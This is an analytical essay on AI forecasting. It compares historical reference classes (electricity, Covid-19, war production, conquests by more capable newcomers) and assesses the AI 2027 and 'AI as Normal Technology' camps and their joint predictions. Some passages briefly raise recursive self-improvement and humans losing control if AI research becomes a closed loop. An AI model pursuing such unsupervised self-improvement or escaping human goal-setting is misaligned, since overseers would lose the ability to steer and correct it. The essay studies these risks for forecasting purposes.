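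Specialists in infectious disease did somewhat better, mainly because they allowed for a wide range of outcomes. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran weekly surveys of epidemic modelers from February to May 2020 and averaged their probabilities. On Mondays and Tuesdays the experts predicted how many American cases there would be by Sunday. In the first four surveys their middle estimate was on average 51% too low. Later estimates were much closer. All 13 combined 90% ranges contained the actual number.

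Their longer-term forecasts were similar. On March 16 the combined forecast gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year, and the actual number was about 337,000. But the low end of the 90% range was 6,000 deaths, about as many as in a mild flu season.

Individual experts were less careful about their uncertainty. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict how many people in Britain would die of Covid-19 that year. The experts' median answer was 30,000 and the public's was 20,000, while the official count reached 75,346. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The official count fell within the range for 36% of the experts and 10% of the public.

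Experts predicted better than the public, which partly supports Alexander's advice to rely on the best available judgement. But the advice gives no reason to prefer growthers to base-raters, because the most reliable forecasts were ranges so wide that they included much of what both camps expected.

### Which AI trend to extend

Forecasters of a virus at least knew what was growing and why. Infected people infect others, so more cases lead to more new ones, and anyone could calculate the growth rate from WHO's daily counts. Infections also led to deaths at a fairly predictable rate. The British experts' median estimate was 9.5 deaths per 1,000 infections, close to a later estimate of 11.8. Someone who had correctly predicted the number of infections could therefore have predicted the number of deaths fairly accurately.

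A forecaster of AI first has to choose whether to extrapolate capability, users, revenue or economic effect. No known ratio converts one of these into another, and their limits differ. For instance, there aren't enough people for ChatGPT's user numbers to double more than twice again, but we can't infer from that how capable the models will become.

In his reply, Alexander mentions a study, new at the time, which found that AI made programmers less productive. He joked that if even a harmful tool spreads this fast, a useful one would spread much faster. He may be right, and the tools have improved greatly since. But if the study was correct, programmers were adopting AI quickly while it made them less productive, so a forecast of productivity based on user growth would have wrongly predicted a gain.

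Research output has the same problem. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they doubt that new ideas are replacing old ones any faster. Alexander also distrusts paper counts, which are easy to inflate. He prefers Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, which he says also show rapid progress.

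The closest equivalent to contagion is recursive self-improvement, since each advance would speed up the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a sudden jump. Alexander replied that he doesn't expect a jump either, since even a curve that grows faster than exponentially is continuous. This is a growther's argument with a plausible mechanism, but the rate of AI progress is much less certain than the virus's growth rate was. Forecasters could calculate the virus's growth rate from daily case counts, whereas AI 2027's 25-fold research speed-up came from surveys and judgement.

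AI's growth may not slow the way Covid-19's did. Governments and ordinary people were trying to stop the virus, and they slowed it long before it ran out of people to infect. AI companies and their investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI grow faster. Someone who expects AI's growth to slow as early as the virus's did needs a different reason, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, or the public backlash that Narayanan thinks is possible.

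## Choosing between rival reference classes

The forecasters who applied base rates to Covid could have calculated either zero out of two or three out of five, depending on which earlier outbreaks they counted. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event determines which class a forecaster should use. The precedents for AI range from about two years to more than forty, so a forecast depends mostly on which precedent the forecaster chooses.

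There is no formula for choosing between rival reference classes. But in November 2025, authors from both camps agreed that the choice depends on whether strong AGI arrives soon. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

### Why there is no formula

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the reference class problem arises for other theories of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability as the frequency of an event within some class. Many philosophers had treated it as a problem only for frequentists.

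If a probability is just somebody's degree of belief and no rule constrains that belief, it is hard to see why anyone should act on it. If a rule requires beliefs to match observed frequencies, the believer still has to decide which frequencies to use, which is the reference class problem again. Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. A driver who buys car insurance has one probability of crashing given that he is nineteen and another given that he drives a small hatchback, but there may be no further probability that these two estimate.

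Insurers can choose between rival groupings of drivers because they have records of millions of them. They can check which grouping best predicted last year's crashes and then combine several groupings. Nobody can do this with the precedents for AI, because there are only a few, different things were measured in each, and the outcome we might use them to predict hasn't happened yet.

People also keep adding new reference classes. Programmable Mutter treats AI as a social technology, a class that includes markets and bureaucracies. Neither side's list of precedents includes anything similar.

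### Reference class tennis

In 2008, Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson treated advanced AI as the next in his series of growth modes, after farming and industry. Each of those had made growth much faster without putting one small group in charge of everyone else, so he expected AI to speed up the whole economy rather than give a single project control of the world.

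Yudkowsky thought this series left out the most important point, that no farm or factory had ever redesigned the intelligence that built it. He accepted that past cases are a good guide to when students will finish an essay, because the next essay is much like the last. For something fundamentally new, he preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only rough answers.

Some writers call this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side cites the Industrial Revolution, the other cites the evolution of the human brain, and history can't settle the argument because each side relies on a different part of it. The dispute between Narayanan and Kokotajlo over electricity and wartime industry is a later example.

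Yudkowsky also objected to reference classes whose members resemble one another more than any of them resembles the new case. This test is useful, but its result depends on the kind of AI. A chatbot is about as similar to a personal computer as a personal computer is to an electric motor, since a person operates all three. A superintelligence that runs its own factories would resemble the computer and the motor less than they resemble each other.

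### Kokotajlo against the "outside view"

Psychologists call forecasting from similar past cases the "outside view", and forecasting from the details of the present case the "inside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, written four years before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that people stop using both phrases. He had once promoted the outside view after reading Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters.

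He complained that people used "outside view" to mean almost anything. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the methods people called by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and finding a claim too weird to believe. A model of AI timelines by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra appeared on both this list and his list of inside-view methods. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He thought people were using the good reputation reference classes had earned in research to lend credibility to their gut feelings.

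Kokotajlo didn't object to reference classes, but he wanted people to distinguish them from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. In one of his sample sentences for an analogy, the speaker is torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, but leans towards the species. By Kokotajlo's standard, most of the precedents in this dispute are analogies, including his own comparison with the Second World War. The larger samples, such as Comin and Hobijn's 15 technologies, come closest to being real reference classes.

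He also criticised forecasters' popular practice of making several estimates by different methods and averaging them with intuitive weights. He said this was not what Tetlock recommended, and admitted to having done it himself.

In a critical review below the essay, one reader objected that people misuse the word "truth" too, and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own predictions. Another reader thought the two phrases still marked a real difference, between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. The reviewer's milder advice was to say more precisely what one means. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his original version.

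The second reader's distinction between patterns and mechanisms helps here. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity for a pattern and malpractice liability for a mechanism. Kokotajlo likewise uses both the pattern of wartime production and the mechanism of AI that improves AI, and a critic can dispute the pattern without disputing the mechanism.

### A charge of inconsistency

Narayanan and Kapoor seem inconsistent about reference classes. In a passage that Alexander quotes on the AI Futures Project blog, they write that a well-founded probability needs either a reference class, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They say AI risk has neither. Yet they forecast AI's diffusion from the history of earlier technologies, which they treat much like a reference class.

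Alexander made a slightly different criticism. He attacked the claim about risk, particularly its contrast between an asteroid strike and nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a risk speculative, but not the risk of nuclear war, whose probability reflects how unpredictable events are. Alexander replied that forecasters disagree intensely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%.

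He also tried the obvious base rate, which is one nuclear conflict in about 80 years. Over the 25 years to 2050 it would give:

1 − (79/80)^25 ≈ 27%

This falls comfortably between the two Metaculus figures. But as Alexander pointed out, the base rate would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television and pressed the button. Forecasters have to adjust it for what they know, and then they start to disagree. Alexander concluded that AI is the same kind of case as nuclear war, but harder.

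The two claims are still compatible, because they are about different outcomes. New technologies have spread through economies many times, whereas AI has never caused a global catastrophe. Similarly, a pharmacologist may predict from related drugs how quickly the body will absorb a new one, but not whether it has a rare and fatal side effect.

Reconciling them weakens the forecast of decades, however. Earlier technologies are a good guide to AI's diffusion only if AI remains a tool that people operate. The catastrophe whose probability Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate involves AI that people no longer operate. If nobody can say how likely such AI is, nobody can say how likely it is that change will take decades. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that change will take decades if AI remains a tool.

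Their advice to treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies needs no base rate, so the charge applies only to their timescale.

### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more disciplined way to use analogies in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They described eight real conflicts to experts and asked them to predict the decisions the parties had made. Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible decisions each one suggested. The researchers then derived a forecast from these answers.

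| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. The structured method helped, especially when experts knew their analogies from firsthand experience, but more than half of its forecasts were still wrong. The questions were also easier than those about AI, because the experts only had to choose from a short list of outcomes.

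In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012), Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested a method that weights past cases by their similarity to the new one. In one study, private equity investors' estimates for a current deal tended to be rosier than the results of comparable deals they had seen. In the other, a weighted set of past films predicted a new film's revenue better than the single film that first came to mind. Kokotajlo's use of a single war is closer to the single-film method. But hundreds of new films come out every year, so forecasters can learn which similarities matter, and nobody has had that kind of practice with general-purpose technologies.

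The best-known evidence for the outside view comes from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the winning team recruited thousands of volunteers and gave a random subset a one-hour training module, which made their forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. The module also covered probability and common biases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reference classes. Most of the questions concerned events less than about a year away.

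Even so, the result is good evidence against the view that reference class tennis makes base rates useless. Tournament questions also belong to many classes, and forecasters who learn to use base rates, among other techniques, still do better on average. But the technique may improve on careless guessing and still be too imprecise to decide between a forecast of five years and one of fifty.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors, has also studied how often technology jumps suddenly. Its researchers examined nearly 40 measures of technological progress and found ten events that clearly advanced a measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The first atomic bombs did this for explosive power per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did it for the speed of messages across the ocean.

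Such jumps are rare, but they do happen. The ten events don't give a base rate for AI, because the researchers looked partly where they already suspected jumps. Neither camp is predicting a jump in this sense anyway, since a steep but continuous curve wouldn't count as a discontinuity in the survey.

### Six precedents side by side

The table compares the six main precedents by what set their pace.

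| Precedent | What people measured | How long it took | What set the pace | Does AI share that cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | Electric share of factory power | 46 years from the first motor to 78% | Old equipment, power supply, know-how, redesign of work | Redesign of work, yes; old equipment, mainly in physical industries |
| Prediction tools in hospitals and courts | Replacement of older statistical methods | Decades for methods in general; about half of Epic's customers had not switched after almost three years | Small improvements, safety, institutional buying | Yes for unsupervised use in risky work; much less for chatbots |
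| ChatGPT | Weekly users | 3 years and 8 months to reach a billion | A free product on devices people already owned | Yes for new software; no for robots or reorganised firms |
| American war production | Output of military goods | 2 to 4 years to the peak | Government orders and money, proven designs | Only if a government mobilises |
| More capable newcomers | Who ended up in control | 2 years for the Aztec capital; about 30,000 for the Neanderthals | Local allies, disease, shared knowledge | Allies and shared knowledge, possibly; disease, no |
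| Covid-19 | Confirmed cases | Doubling in about 3 days in early March 2020 and 13 days in early April | Contagion, then people's efforts to stop it | Only if AI research speeds up AI research |

The durations range so widely partly because they measure different things. People can sign up for a chatbot in a minute, but widespread sign-ups don't mean that factories have been rebuilt. Even when cases are compared on a single outcome, a shared cause matters more than overall resemblance. A law firm has little in common with a textile mill, but the mill's history is still relevant to how the firm will reorganise its work.

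Matching causes in this way works better than asking which precedent AI resembles most, but it still requires judgement. Alexander and Narayanan could both accept the table and still disagree about whether AI companies will continue to depend on human staff as much as a law firm does.

### The trouble with a weighted average

The natural compromise is to give every precedent some weight. Suppose a forecaster settles on durations of 40, 20 and 4 years, very roughly those of factory motors, personal computers and war production. She gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. A geometric mean suits durations because it treats an estimate that is twice too long as no worse than one that is twice too short:

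40^0.6 × 20^0.3 × 4^0.1 ≈ 26 years

A colleague who is more impressed by the war uses weights of 20%, 30% and 50%:

40^0.2 × 20^0.3 × 4^0.5 ≈ 10 years

The two sides agree on every historical fact, yet one forecast is two and a half times as long as the other. By weighting the precedents differently, they could get any answer between 4 and 40 years. Rating the similarity of each precedent, as Lovallo and colleagues recommend, would at least make the weights explicit, but the two sides disagree about how similar each precedent is to AI.

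The 26-year average also mixes different outcomes, so it is not an estimate of any of them. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around motors, people took 20 years to get computers, and a government took 4 years to redirect industry.

An average can also be a figure that neither camp expects. If AI stays a tool, adaptation may take 40 years, but if it replaces human workers entirely, adaptation may take only four. A plan built around 26 years would suit neither case.

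In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor regard their own view and AI 2027 as two different accounts of how technology changes society, so a mixture of the two risks contradicting itself. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. That is a good reason to consider the two possibilities separately, but it doesn't justify ignoring the less likely one.

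### If strong AGI comes, which class applies?

A conditional forecast keeps them apart. The forecaster first estimates the probability *p* that strong AGI will arrive within ten years. She then asks separately how likely it is that AI will transform the economy within, say, fifteen years, once if strong AGI arrives and once if it doesn't. With invented values of 80% and 10% for these two cases, the overall probability is:

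p × 80% + (1 − p) × 10%

Someone who puts *p* at 60% gets a total of 52%, and someone who puts it at 5% gets about 14%. They agree about what history implies in each case and disagree only about *p*. If the second person raised her 10% to 20% after reading more about ChatGPT, her total would rise only to 23%. On these numbers, further argument about adoption matters less than evidence about strong AGI.

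This method is in the spirit of Hájek's proposal, since it keeps the condition attached to every probability taken from history. It also shows that the precedents are more useful if strong AGI doesn't arrive, because forecasters can then learn from a fairly good set of past technologies. For the case where it does arrive, they have only a war that depended on human workers and a few conquests by people who couldn't copy themselves. A forecast for that case should cover a wide range, and the 80% above is much less secure than the 10%.

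### What both sides signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, has the same structure. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft. The idea came from a two-day workshop in July 2025, where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

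The AI 2027 team accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Before then, they expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to other tasks, including inside AI companies. They expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. In a footnote, they add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

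Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". This follows partly from the definition of strong AGI. When a company automates a task today, its staff switch to whatever the machine can't do and become the new bottleneck. Strong AGI would be better than people at switching too, so that kind of bottleneck would disappear.

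They also don't expect this condition to be met. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, so nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone. It would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, two to four years later than the medians they gave when they published AI 2027.

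Both sides now agree that electricity is a good precedent for today's chatbots and a bad one for strong AGI. They still disagree about whether AI can get from chatbots to strong AGI mostly inside AI companies, and none of the six precedents is much help in settling that.

### "Unless and until"

Narayanan set a similar condition in his July 2026 keynote, saying his view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but said he wasn't losing sleep over it.

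The word "discontinuity" is a poor choice for the condition. AI 2027 predicts a smooth curve, so its scenario could come true without a discontinuity. If Narayanan means any change large enough to break the framework, no evidence could refute the claim, because any counterexample would count as the exception. The condition would be clearer if it were stated in terms of human involvement, for instance whether AI research can go on without people choosing the goals and checking the results.

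Narayanan came close to this in a post that September, responding to an Anthropic chart that tracks how much of the company's own work AI has automated. He distinguished automating tasks from automating the whole process. He predicted that in most cognitive jobs even complete automation of tasks would bring no sudden change, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He thought humans could lose control of the process if AI research became a closed loop with no people in it, and he suggested regulating that loop directly.

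For this prediction he used a more recent precedent than electricity. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. He wrote that many teams had since roughly reached that point but still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. The automation of coding resembles the automation of AI research much more closely than factory motors do. But it is a single case observed for about a year, and he acknowledged that it guarantees nothing.

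The keynote also offered advice to people who can't decide which history applies. If AI will soon replace everything they do, it may make sense to make money quickly. If it will amplify what they can do, this is the best time to build skills. Narayanan argued that people who wrongly bet on replacement would waste the best years for learning. This is a fair warning, but he didn't examine the opposite mistake of spending years on skills that AI then makes worthless.

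### The joint predictions after one year

The joint essay contains several predictions that events can contradict. Most run until 2027 or later, so the table gives only an early assessment.

| Joint prediction | Can be judged | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not exist | Start of 2029 | Correct so far |
| AI may match experts on all the main benchmarks of 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | Well on the way, with many of them largely solved |
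| Partial automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | About twice the earlier pace at one company |
| AI will not work on its own for long periods | Until strong AGI | Doubtful |
| AI will not independently discover new science | Start of 2029 | Depends on the meaning of "independently" |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Too early to say |

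The first prediction depends on what people still do. In August 2026 the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement and humans were still selecting the research goals, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This also complicates the prediction about science, which depends on whether a discovery counts as independent when people chose the question. If it does, AI was already making independent discoveries in 2026 by solving open problems, more than two years before the date in the essay. If it doesn't, the prediction may still be right.

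The authors seem to have been too cautious on autonomy. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes how Carlini, the convener of the joint essay, used a group of AI agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

The best evidence on research speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with code, with substantial uncertainty. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, then AI accounts for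 0.8 of the increase, and the company would have progressed at 1.2 without it:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

So AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a good deal more than Narayanan's software precedent might suggest and far less than the 25-fold speed-up in AI 2027. Anthropic had written in May that its Claude model produced 80% of the company's merged code, so automating most of the coding produced nowhere near a fivefold gain. That fits the joint prediction about bottlenecks, but it also fits the early part of AI 2027.

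Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their scenario in early 2026 and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI companies' revenue later overtook the forecast. The speed-up in research was behind schedule, mainly because Kokotajlo and Lifland had overestimated how large it already was in early 2025.

Kokotajlo's older forecast, a 2021 story about the years up to 2026, gives a longer record. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which they report Kokotajlo conceded. He told Asterisk, in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been lucky with some of the exact years and that a complete story is much less likely to come true than a few separate claims. One forecaster's record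 is a small sample, but it suggests trusting him more on AI's capabilities than on how people will use them.

### Observations that could separate the two views

The two camps said in their joint essay that they were working on metrics that would show which future is coming before it arrives. But their views predict much the same things until strong AGI is close, so an indicator has to measure something on which they differ earlier.

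Ordinary benchmarks are poor tests for choosing between the reference classes, since both camps expect AI to master them soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will make the underlying jobs easy to automate. AI 2027 agrees that there is a gap between benchmark performance and job automation but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests of research skill as important evidence. Low scores can also mislead, for instance if an agent fails only because a website's check for human users blocks it.

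*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) focuses on long, messy tasks in real settings. For example, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an AI run a small shop in an office. Researchers often have to step in during these trials and then read the agent's logs to judge how it did. The results show what an agent can do outside a neatly structured test, but there are too few trials to estimate its reliability.

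Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. They consider reaching that level of capability necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. If little changed for years after agents reached it, that would support their account of slow adaptation, while rapid change soon afterwards would count against it.

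Cotra, whose timelines model appeared on both of Kokotajlo's lists, wants evidence from inside companies. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports three indicators that she considers most important: observed productivity gains, the extent to which AI makes decisions within companies, and rigorous tests of AI's real-world effects. The second is probably the most useful for this dispute, because a company can let AI write all its code while people still decide what to build, and the two camps disagree about how long that will last.

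How much automation speeds up research could distinguish between the two views even earlier. If AI came to do nearly every research task at a leading company and progress stayed at about twice its old pace for several years, the explosive progress in AI 2027 would look much less likely. But if progress reached five or ten times the old pace while people still set the goals, Narayanan's human bottleneck would turn out to be weak. Both camps could write down such thresholds in advance.

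Outsiders would struggle to check the result, however. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Both sides agree in the joint essay that AI companies should publish information about capability trends quickly, because a rapid advance in secret would be dangerous. The same information would help to settle which side is right.
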